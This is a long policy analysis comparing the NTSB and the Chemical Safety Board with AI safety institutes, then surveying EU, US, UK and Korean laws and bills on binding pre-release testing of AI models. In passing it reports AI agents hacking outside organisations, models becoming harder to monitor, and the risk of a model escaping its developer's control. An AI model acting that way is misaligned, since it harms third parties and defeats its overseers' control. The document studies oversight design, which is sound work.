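Like the NTSB, the CSB can issue subpoenas, and lawyers can't use its conclusions in damages suits. The deadline for responding to its recommendations is longer than for the NTSB's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the secretary of labor, whose department includes the workplace safety regulator OSHA, have 180 days to answer a recommendation in writing and must give reasons if they reject any part of it.

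The CSB has issued more than 1,000 recommendations and in recent years has reported closing more than four-fifths of them. The board closes some recommendations after a refusal, so not every closed recommendation was accepted. According to WTOP News, companies, trade associations and state regulators later adopted many of the recommendations. Federal regulators, which WTOP does not list, have been the hardest to persuade.

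The CSB's recommendation on combustible dust shows this best. Fine dust from sugar, wood, plastic or metal can explode when it hangs in the air near a spark. Three dust explosions killed 14 people in the United States in 2003. The CSB then studied the problem nationally and counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, with 119 deaths. In November 2006 it recommended that OSHA write a standard for general industry. A federal standard had covered grain elevators since the late 1980s, so regulators already knew such a rule was possible.

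In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and 14 workers died. The House passed a bill that year to force OSHA to act, but the Senate never voted on it. OSHA began work on a dust standard in 2009 but dropped it from its agenda in 2017, relying instead on inspections under its existing rules. General industry still has no federal dust standard.

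The Imperial Sugar explosion and the Chatsworth collision happened seven months apart. In each case an investigating board had already recommended a remedy, and the deaths were national news. Congress passed a law requiring railways to install positive train control, but OSHA didn't use its existing power to write a dust standard. Dust is probably also harder to regulate, because one rule would have to cover thousands of very different workplaces, while the train control requirement applied to a few dozen railways.

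Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), a blog post, says that the CSB's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on remote isolation equipment had been open for more than two years in November 2026. This equipment lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. An agency can therefore satisfy the law by replying in writing within 180 days, long before anything changes in a factory.

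### Six attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

The Trump administration has tried to abolish the CSB six times since 2017, arguing that the EPA and OSHA already do the same work. According to *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the administration has also complained that the CSB recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce". An advisory body can therefore lose support because it lacks enforcement power, which is also why industry tolerates it. The CSB has done little to please the administration, and in 2026 it called a plan to weaken chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards".

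Congress has rejected every previous attempt to close the Chemical Safety Board. For fiscal 2026, it passed a bill that included $14 million for the board, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The administration has again proposed closing the board in fiscal 2027, and a House subcommittee has approved $8.2 million, a 41% cut, Safety+Health reported.

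On 26 May 2026 a tank imploded at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. In June the House committee approved the full $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The timing suggests that the accident helped save the budget, although the full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve it. The board was still issuing warnings in late November.

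The CSB has survived in a weak state. A president can leave a board's seats empty even if Congress won't abolish it. The CSB hasn't had all five of its members since 2011, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’* quotes a congresswoman who put the number of vacancies at three in May 2026.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had less protection because no act of Congress established it. President Biden created it by executive order, partly on the NTSB's model, to investigate major hacks, and it had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. The British and American AI institutes also lack a founding act, so either government could close its institute without repealing a law.

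### Five conditions for influence

Most of the two boards' influence seems to come from five conditions:

- **Compelled evidence.** A company can't prevent an embarrassing finding by keeping its records to itself.
- **Publication.** Outsiders can see what the board found and press the recipient to act.
- **A duty to respond.** A regulator that refuses has to explain itself, which gives critics something specific to challenge.
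- **A regulator able to act.** Someone can turn advice into an order when a company won't follow it.
- **Visible accidents.** Deaths make the danger hard to deny and give legislators a reason to act.

Cheap changes seem to need only some of these conditions, while expensive ones need more. De Havilland Canada had no duty to respond, but it faced a published finding about ten deaths, and the repair cost little. The NTSB could rely on its subpoena power, its public reports and, from 1975, the duty to respond, yet railways still ran trains without automatic braking for decades. OSHA was able to act on dust, which met one of the conditions, but it wasn't willing to.

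The table compares the boards with the AI institutes.

| Condition | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | US centre | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compelled evidence | Subpoena, with court enforcement | Subpoena | None; developers choose what to share | None; developers choose what to share |
| Publication | Recommendations and official replies are public by law | Publishes its investigations and recommendations | At the administration's discretion | Frequent, but at the government's discretion |
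| Duty to respond | Transportation secretary, within 90 days | EPA and labor secretary, within 180 days | None known | None known |
| Regulator able to act | Yes, including the FAA and FRA | Yes, the EPA and OSHA | No general regulator of releases; the Commerce Department has used export controls | No general regulator of releases; existing regulators cover some uses |
| Visible accidents | Frequent | Less frequent, but often deadly | A few hacking incidents in 2026 | A few hacking incidents in 2026 |

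The institutes are weakest in their power to compel evidence and to require a response to their findings. It is less clear whether they have a regulator able to act on those findings. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 showed that an American agency could stop the sale of a model within hours. But no known rule required the department to consider the US centre's findings or to explain how it had used them. A duty to respond would require both, without giving the centre any power over releases.

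The power to compel evidence lets a board observe more. Publication and the duty to respond strengthen its indirect control by making its advice harder to ignore. Neither gives it direct control. If an AI institute gained both, it would probably get more repairs and better explanations, but the boards' history gives little reason to expect that it could also get companies to accept costly delays.

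### A crash is different from a test result

The comparison with the boards has a serious weakness. The boards mostly investigate after something has gone wrong, whereas the institutes test models before release, which makes their findings easier to dispute. The seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay was beyond dispute, and investigators could examine the part that had come apart. An institute that finds a weakness in an unreleased model has to persuade the developer that criminals will find it too, that the other safeguards won't stop them, and that the harm would justify a delay, and the developer can reasonably disagree on each point.

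The NTSB expects recipients to take several years to act on a typical recommendation. Changes made that slowly can still save lives in aviation because aircraft types can stay in use for decades. De Havilland's Otter, the type that crashed near Mutiny Bay, first flew in 1951, and a better manual for it is still useful in 2026. Few AI models stay in use long enough to benefit from a recommendation that takes years to carry out.

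In the earlier example, testers found a dangerous weakness on day 15 and the developer launched on day 22. A 90-day deadline for responding would fall on day 105, almost twelve weeks after the launch. Even the 30 days that the NTSB requests for urgent recommendations would end on day 45. To ensure a response before launch, a rule would therefore need to set a deadline of a few days or require the developer to delay the launch until it has responded.

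The boards also have less to lose than AI safety institutes do by offending a company. If Boeing resents a report, the NTSB can still subpoena its records after the next accident, whereas an institute could lose access to a developer's next model. The NTSB launched 242 domestic investigations in 2025, so its staff can see which problems recur, while the institutes have far fewer real incidents to learn from.

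Some of the boards' work is closer to the testing that AI safety institutes do. The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations after the blowout on flight 1282, although nobody had died. In February 2025, a Learjet's landing gear failed in Arizona. That October, before finishing its investigation, the NTSB warned the FAA that mechanics could assemble the same part wrongly on other Learjets without noticing. Like an institute, it was trying to prevent a future accident, but it already had evidence from one that had damaged an aircraft and killed a pilot.

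### Would an AI accident board be a closer match?

The boards may be a better example to follow for investigating AI incidents than for testing new models. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, for instance, had OpenAI's permission and only six days. A board with the NTSB's powers could have subpoenaed the logs, chosen which employees to question, kept investigating until it understood the cause, and published its findings without OpenAI's approval.

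This match is closer in several ways. The event has already happened, so investigators don't have to argue about whether it could, and they don't have to finish before a launch. The NTSB's investigation of flight 1282 took more than 17 months, and an AI developer would have replaced the model involved by then. But the causes can long outlast the model. If nobody at a company had the authority to stop a test, or if its monitoring missed half of its agents, the same problem would affect the next model. Boeing's missing record is a similar fault that could affect many aircraft.

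Independence would still be important. UK AISI published a detailed report on its own incident that month, but it was investigating tests its own staff had set up. The NTSB does not normally let an airline write the official report on its own crash.

An AI accident board would also have trouble finding out about accidents. A plane crash is hard to miss, but an agent can break into a computer without anyone noticing. UK AISI took three days to detect what its own test agents were doing. The board would depend on companies to report incidents, including ones that only they knew about.

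Investigating AI incidents after they happen could not replace testing models before release. A society can learn from a hacked website and repair the damage, but waiting to learn from a pathogen that a model had helped someone make would be much worse.

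## Laws and bills that give evaluators binding powers

Supporters and critics of AI laws often speak of "mandatory testing" as if it were a single power, but a law can give officials three different ones:

- a power to demand access to a model, its records or the people who built it;
- a power to demand changes, such as a stronger safeguard;
- a power to forbid release, either by stopping a launch or by taking a model off the market.

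In the 21-day example, a tested repair would have been ready on day 27, five days after the launch. The institute could have kept testing until then if it had the power to demand access, but customers would already have had the flawed model. If it could also demand changes, it could have ordered the repair, though the developer might still have launched on day 22 and finished the work afterwards. The institute would have needed the power to forbid release in order to move the launch to day 28.

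Laws that forbid release also differ in what a developer must do before it can launch. Some proposals require it to take part in a test, and others require it to get an official's approval. Under the first kind, a developer could do badly on the test and still launch.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act contains all three powers, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

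The usual first step is a request for documents or information under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 91* says the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer has to supply and the deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system and says developers can be fined for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

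Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may do this if the information gathered under Article 91 was not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

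The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, along with the ability to inspect and alter the system while it is running. The Commission can also ask for everything the developer's employees can see. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity, so that engineers can't watch the test and prepare for it. On paper, this is far more access than any developer is publicly known to have given the British or American institute.

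The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The private evaluators who know frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, so this rule could leave the Commission with few people to choose from.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article calls each of these a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined.

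Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

That would be too slow to stop an imminent launch, but the implementing regulation has a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest thing in EU law to a hold on a release. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous test result might not be enough, because the Commission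 would also have to identify the rule that the developer seems to have broken.

### Why this is not advance approval

An AI developer can sell a model in the EU without applying for authorisation, as a company selling a new medicine must, unless the Commission intervenes. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has met the threshold for systemic risk, or will meet it, and must do its own evaluations.

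It is also unclear how early the Commission can intervene. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 neither clearly permits this nor rules it out, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers quoted in press reports think this exemption means that incidents during testing are not covered by the Act.

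There is also a reasonable argument that these powers cover unreleased models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its first large training run. Some of the developer's duties would also mean little if they began at launch, since a developer can hardly assess and reduce a model's risks without working on it before release. The EU's courts would have to decide, and until they do, a developer could challenge a demand for an unreleased model and perhaps launch it before the dispute was over.

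### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of letters. In one, the Office asked about the security of models, testing by outsiders and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

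Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when a "simple" request concerns some AI products rather than the models they run on, a company doesn't have to answer but can be fined for a misleading reply. It isn't clear whether the same applies to requests about models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that all the leading companies had answered the safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

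In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the story, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. This is some evidence that a power to demand information is useful even when companies cooperate.

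On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports. But she also said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company can be fined for hiding an incident, but it can't answer a request for information with facts it doesn't have.

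*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By early December, however, there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine against a developer of a general-purpose model. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

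Four months is a short time for a new enforcement office, and starting with questions is normal. The Commission may also not be ready to do much testing of its own. It was still building secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Employee-level access to a frontier model would be of little use without the staff and equipment to study it.

### A test that a company could fail and still launch

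The best-known US bill on compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, rather than at the US centre. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request.

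The bill would forbid developers to release such a model unless they complied with these duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. For a hypothetical company with sales of $20 billion a year, the minimum would be only about 2% of daily sales, though a court could set a higher amount.

The bill would give officials a strong power to demand access, enforced by a ban on release, but unlike a licensing law it sets no standard that a model must meet. A company that gave officials its model and everything else they asked for could apparently release the model despite an alarming result. The programme would report its findings and propose a permanent system of oversight, so Congress would decide later whether a bad result should stop a release. The ban covers release outside the company but not internal deployment.

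Other bills would have given the US centre a basis in law. In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but neither became law. Both would have made it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or change its purpose. They kept testing voluntary, so a developer could still have refused access.

### The American bills of 2026

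The hacking incidents of summer 2026 increased support in Congress for stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June. By November, it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

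The power over internal use is unusual and would let the government act on a model that has no customers yet. But the standard is high, so the secretary probably could not delay the release in the 21-day example. The weakness there, an easy way around a cyber safeguard, would be worth fixing before launch but might not amount to an imminent catastrophe.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner's planned SAFE AI Act would give NIST, the US centre's parent agency, a larger role by having it lead a process for testing and verifying models. NIST could run such a process without any power over releases.

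Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

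Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that a federal law should leave states free to go further. The coalition also wanted the government to set the safety standards and independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its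 developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after the order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. A judge would still be a useful check on an administration that wanted to punish a company it disliked. The drawback is that the department would need time to prepare a case and get a ruling before the launch.

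The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the only one of these American proposals that clearly amounts to licensing. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers would then need the government's approval to release such a model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

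None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

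President Trump could also veto the bill, and his June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrow emergency power like Obernolte's therefore has better prospects than a licensing system.

### State laws that require reports

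In 2024, California came close to enacting a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model if it created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without waiting for official approval, but subject to outside audits and possible lawsuits by the state's attorney general. An early version of the bill created a state agency for frontier models, but legislators removed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

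He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Legislators first passed a version that also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped the ban in later amendments. Illinois' SB 315 seems to rely on outside audits. None of the three appears to let a state agency test a model before launch or veto its release, although the states can punish companies that break the reporting rules.

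### Britain and South Korea

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the British election of July 2024. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government has since promised UK AISI more money and asked companies to be more open, but it does not appear to have published a bill by early December, so UK AISI still has none of the three powers.

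South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in law but no authority over companies. The institute studies risks, develops ways to evaluate them and works with institutes abroad. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry, and the minister can investigate breaches and order companies to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release.

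The table classifies the main laws and proposals. "Before" and "after" refer to a model's release.

| Law or proposal | Demand access? | Demand changes? | Forbid release? | When? | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, up to what employees have | Yes | Yes, by restriction, recall or an urgent interim order; no approval needed to launch | After; use before release is disputed | In force |
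| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part | Before | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Incident reports and independent audits | Restrictions in an emergency | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Before and after, including internal use | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Reviews by registered outside evaluators | None known | Yes, through a federal judge | Before and after | Private draft |
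| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes; release needs approval | Before and after | Bill |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | No; reports only | No | No | Reports before and after | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | The minister can investigate breaches | The minister can order corrections | No approval needed to launch | Mainly after | In force |
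| United Kingdom | No | No | No | – | No government bill |

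## What a law on binding pre-release testing must specify

Testing is binding when the law requires it and its result can have legal consequences for a release. The law must settle about a dozen practical questions, and a bad answer to one can undo good answers to the others. For example, a power to stop any dangerous release achieves little if the developer may choose which version of the model to submit.

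### Which models the law covers

Most proposals start with computing power, because developers know before training begins roughly how much they will use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for regulating AI the way the US certifies aircraft, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a threshold of 10²⁵.

Developers learn to build more capable models with fewer resources. *Certified Safe* points out that Gopher, the best model of 2021, scored lower on a common exam than a 2023 model one-fortieth its size. Someone therefore has to keep the threshold up to date, because a fixed one would miss some dangerous small models and, as training budgets grow, catch many harmless large ones. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve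 it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, which is faster but gives officials more discretion.

Some proposals add a financial threshold. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act requires both $100 million worth of computing and $500 million in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. These thresholds spare start-ups the cost of compliance, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting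 strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and the thresholds partly answer that accusation.

A threshold based on what models can do would be more direct, though nobody can apply it until the model exists. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has the further problem that companies can neither see it nor contest the result, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues in Breaking Defense (2026). He adds that companies can decline the program but not the label.

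A law could combine the two kinds of threshold. Developers that use a large amount of computing would have to notify the government, and the model's results on a short set of published capability tests would determine whether it needs a full review. Developers below the computing threshold could run the same tests themselves and report any high score. That would catch some small but capable models, as long as the developers report honestly.

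### What event starts the review

*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer apply to the regulator for permission before training a model, with a forecast of the model's abilities at several stages and proof that its data centre is secure. The main reason is that spies can steal a model as soon as it exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also foresees approval before training and compares it to the permission needed for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The weakness is that the regulator would be judging a forecast. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the system might cover only the release.

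A review that started at internal deployment could have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack earlier. But internal deployment has no obvious start date, because engineers try out a model while it is still training. A law would need to tie the start of the review to an event that an inspector can verify, such as the first time an agent running on the model gets internet access.

Release is much easier to observe, but the law must still define it, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. A sensible rule would treat the first day the public can use the model as its release date, whatever the company calls that version.

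Updates are the hardest to define. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would require a new review after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer could present a new model as an update if the definition is loose, but a strict definition would require another review for every small correction. One option is to require a review when a developer adds more than, say, 10% to the original training computation, weakens a safeguard, or gives the model a new kind of tool. Urgent security repairs should be exempt, because waiting for a review would leave known weaknesses open.

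### What testers are owed

The law can list what a developer must provide or let testers request whatever they need. A list is predictable, but it goes out of date. One written in early 2023 would probably have left out the model's written reasoning, which later became one of the most useful things for testers to read. An open-ended power avoids this problem, but testers could use it to request material that has little to do with safety.

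Proposals differ widely in how much access they would give evaluators. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would give auditors full access to a company's records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, along with reasonable answers to their questions, but it wouldn't guarantee access to the weights.

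Giving evaluators more access to a model also gives thieves more places to attack. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect the model more strictly the more access they have. The law could restrict work on the weights to the developer's offices.

The law should give inspectors a way to check that customers are getting the model that was tested. The developer can provide a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal changes to the filters or instructions around the model, so the developer would have to log those changes separately.

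### What counts as a bad result

A standard can be so strict that no model passes. In June 2026 White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic could release Fable 5 again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The American AI Security Act has a different problem, because it would generally make release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the agency could in effect set the standard one model at a time.

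Other proposals define the harm. The House draft, like Anthropic's later draft bill, defines it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would then know what to prevent but not how unlikely it has to be. Most real disputes would fall somewhere between a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster, which is clearly too high, and a one-in-a-billion chance, which is clearly acceptable.

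The law could also compare a new model with those already on sale. If the new model helps an attacker no more than existing products do, delaying it prevents little harm. Anthropic made roughly this argument about Fable 5. However, if each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, a model ten releases later could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the first.

The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that makes unrequested attacks in more than 1% of runs on a certain test. Testers see no attacks in 30 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. With this result, the developer can't release the model if it has to prove that the rate is below 1%, but can if the government has to prove that the rate is above 1%.

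All these standards assume tests that are good enough to base a legal decision on, and many tests aren't yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy proposals, warns that most of what such a system would need doesn't exist yet, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments.

Anthropic's framework offers a partial solution by letting an agency act if a developer skipped the evaluation, if the evaluator was not independent or qualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. A judge can decide whether testers had five days or twenty much more easily than whether a model is dangerous. The agency could also act if the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own opinion. This protects developers from arbitrary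 decisions, but enforcement then depends heavily on evaluators who may be reluctant to report a finding that could stop a launch.

Congress could also phase in the consequences of a bad result. For the first two years, it might lead only to publication and a written reply. After that, it could justify stopping a release, but only if a second laboratory had repeated the test with similar results. The House draft's audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The expiry date would make legislators look at the evidence again, though the rules could also lapse because Congress was busy with something else.

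### Who tests and who decides

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the NSA's double role under Executive Order 14409, in which the agency helps set the threshold for covered models and also decides which models reach it. As a result, nobody outside the agency has the position and expertise to catch a mistake, and a company could complain about a badly set threshold only to the NSA.

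Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

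This would probably catch technical errors. It would protect less against political pressure, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. So they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it could have its own uses for a model that finds them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* objects more broadly to giving an intelligence agency this role and hiding its evaluations from the public.

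Private evaluators are the main alternative to government testing. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. They may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, so that no company can choose a lenient one.

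*Certified Safe* proposes a separate board for each model, made up of independent experts and agency officials, that would decide at every stage. A simpler arrangement would have one body publish the standard, another test the model, and a third decide whether it can be released and give its reasons. The US centre could then test the model and the commerce secretary could decide, although both would still be under the same president.

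### Thirty days, unless the government objects

*Certified Safe* recommends approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator finds the evidence of the product's safety sufficient. The FDA regulates new drugs this way, and its experts take 6 to 10 months to review an application. After a review that long, most frontier models would no longer be at the frontier.

Two other American systems have a shorter review period and a different default. In one, a company must apply to the FDA before first testing a new drug on people, and the trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The FDA can hold all or part of a trial, for instance because participants would face an unreasonable risk or because the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The trial then has to wait until the FDA is satisfied.

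Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies demand more documents, the companies must wait until 30 days after they have supplied them. To block the merger after that, the government has to persuade a court.

In both systems, an applicant may proceed if the agency doesn't object in time. An understaffed agency therefore can't stop anyone by neglecting the file, and officials have to justify an objection rather than merely withhold approval. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would likewise allow release if the government missed its deadline.

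If a law allows a product to be sold once a review deadline passes, the product can reach the public before anyone has examined it. American drug law once worked this way. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, which later turned out to cause severe birth defects. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the general American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress ended automatic permission and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

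A reviewer of an AI model would face the same temptation to find something missing on day 29. A law can reduce that temptation by allowing only one completeness check, in the first few days, and by giving officials an honest way to ask for more time.

The drug-trial clock is also a better precedent for a limited release to selected users than for a general release. A first drug trial involves a small number of closely watched volunteers, whereas an AI launch can reach millions of people in a day.

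### Powers between advice and a licence

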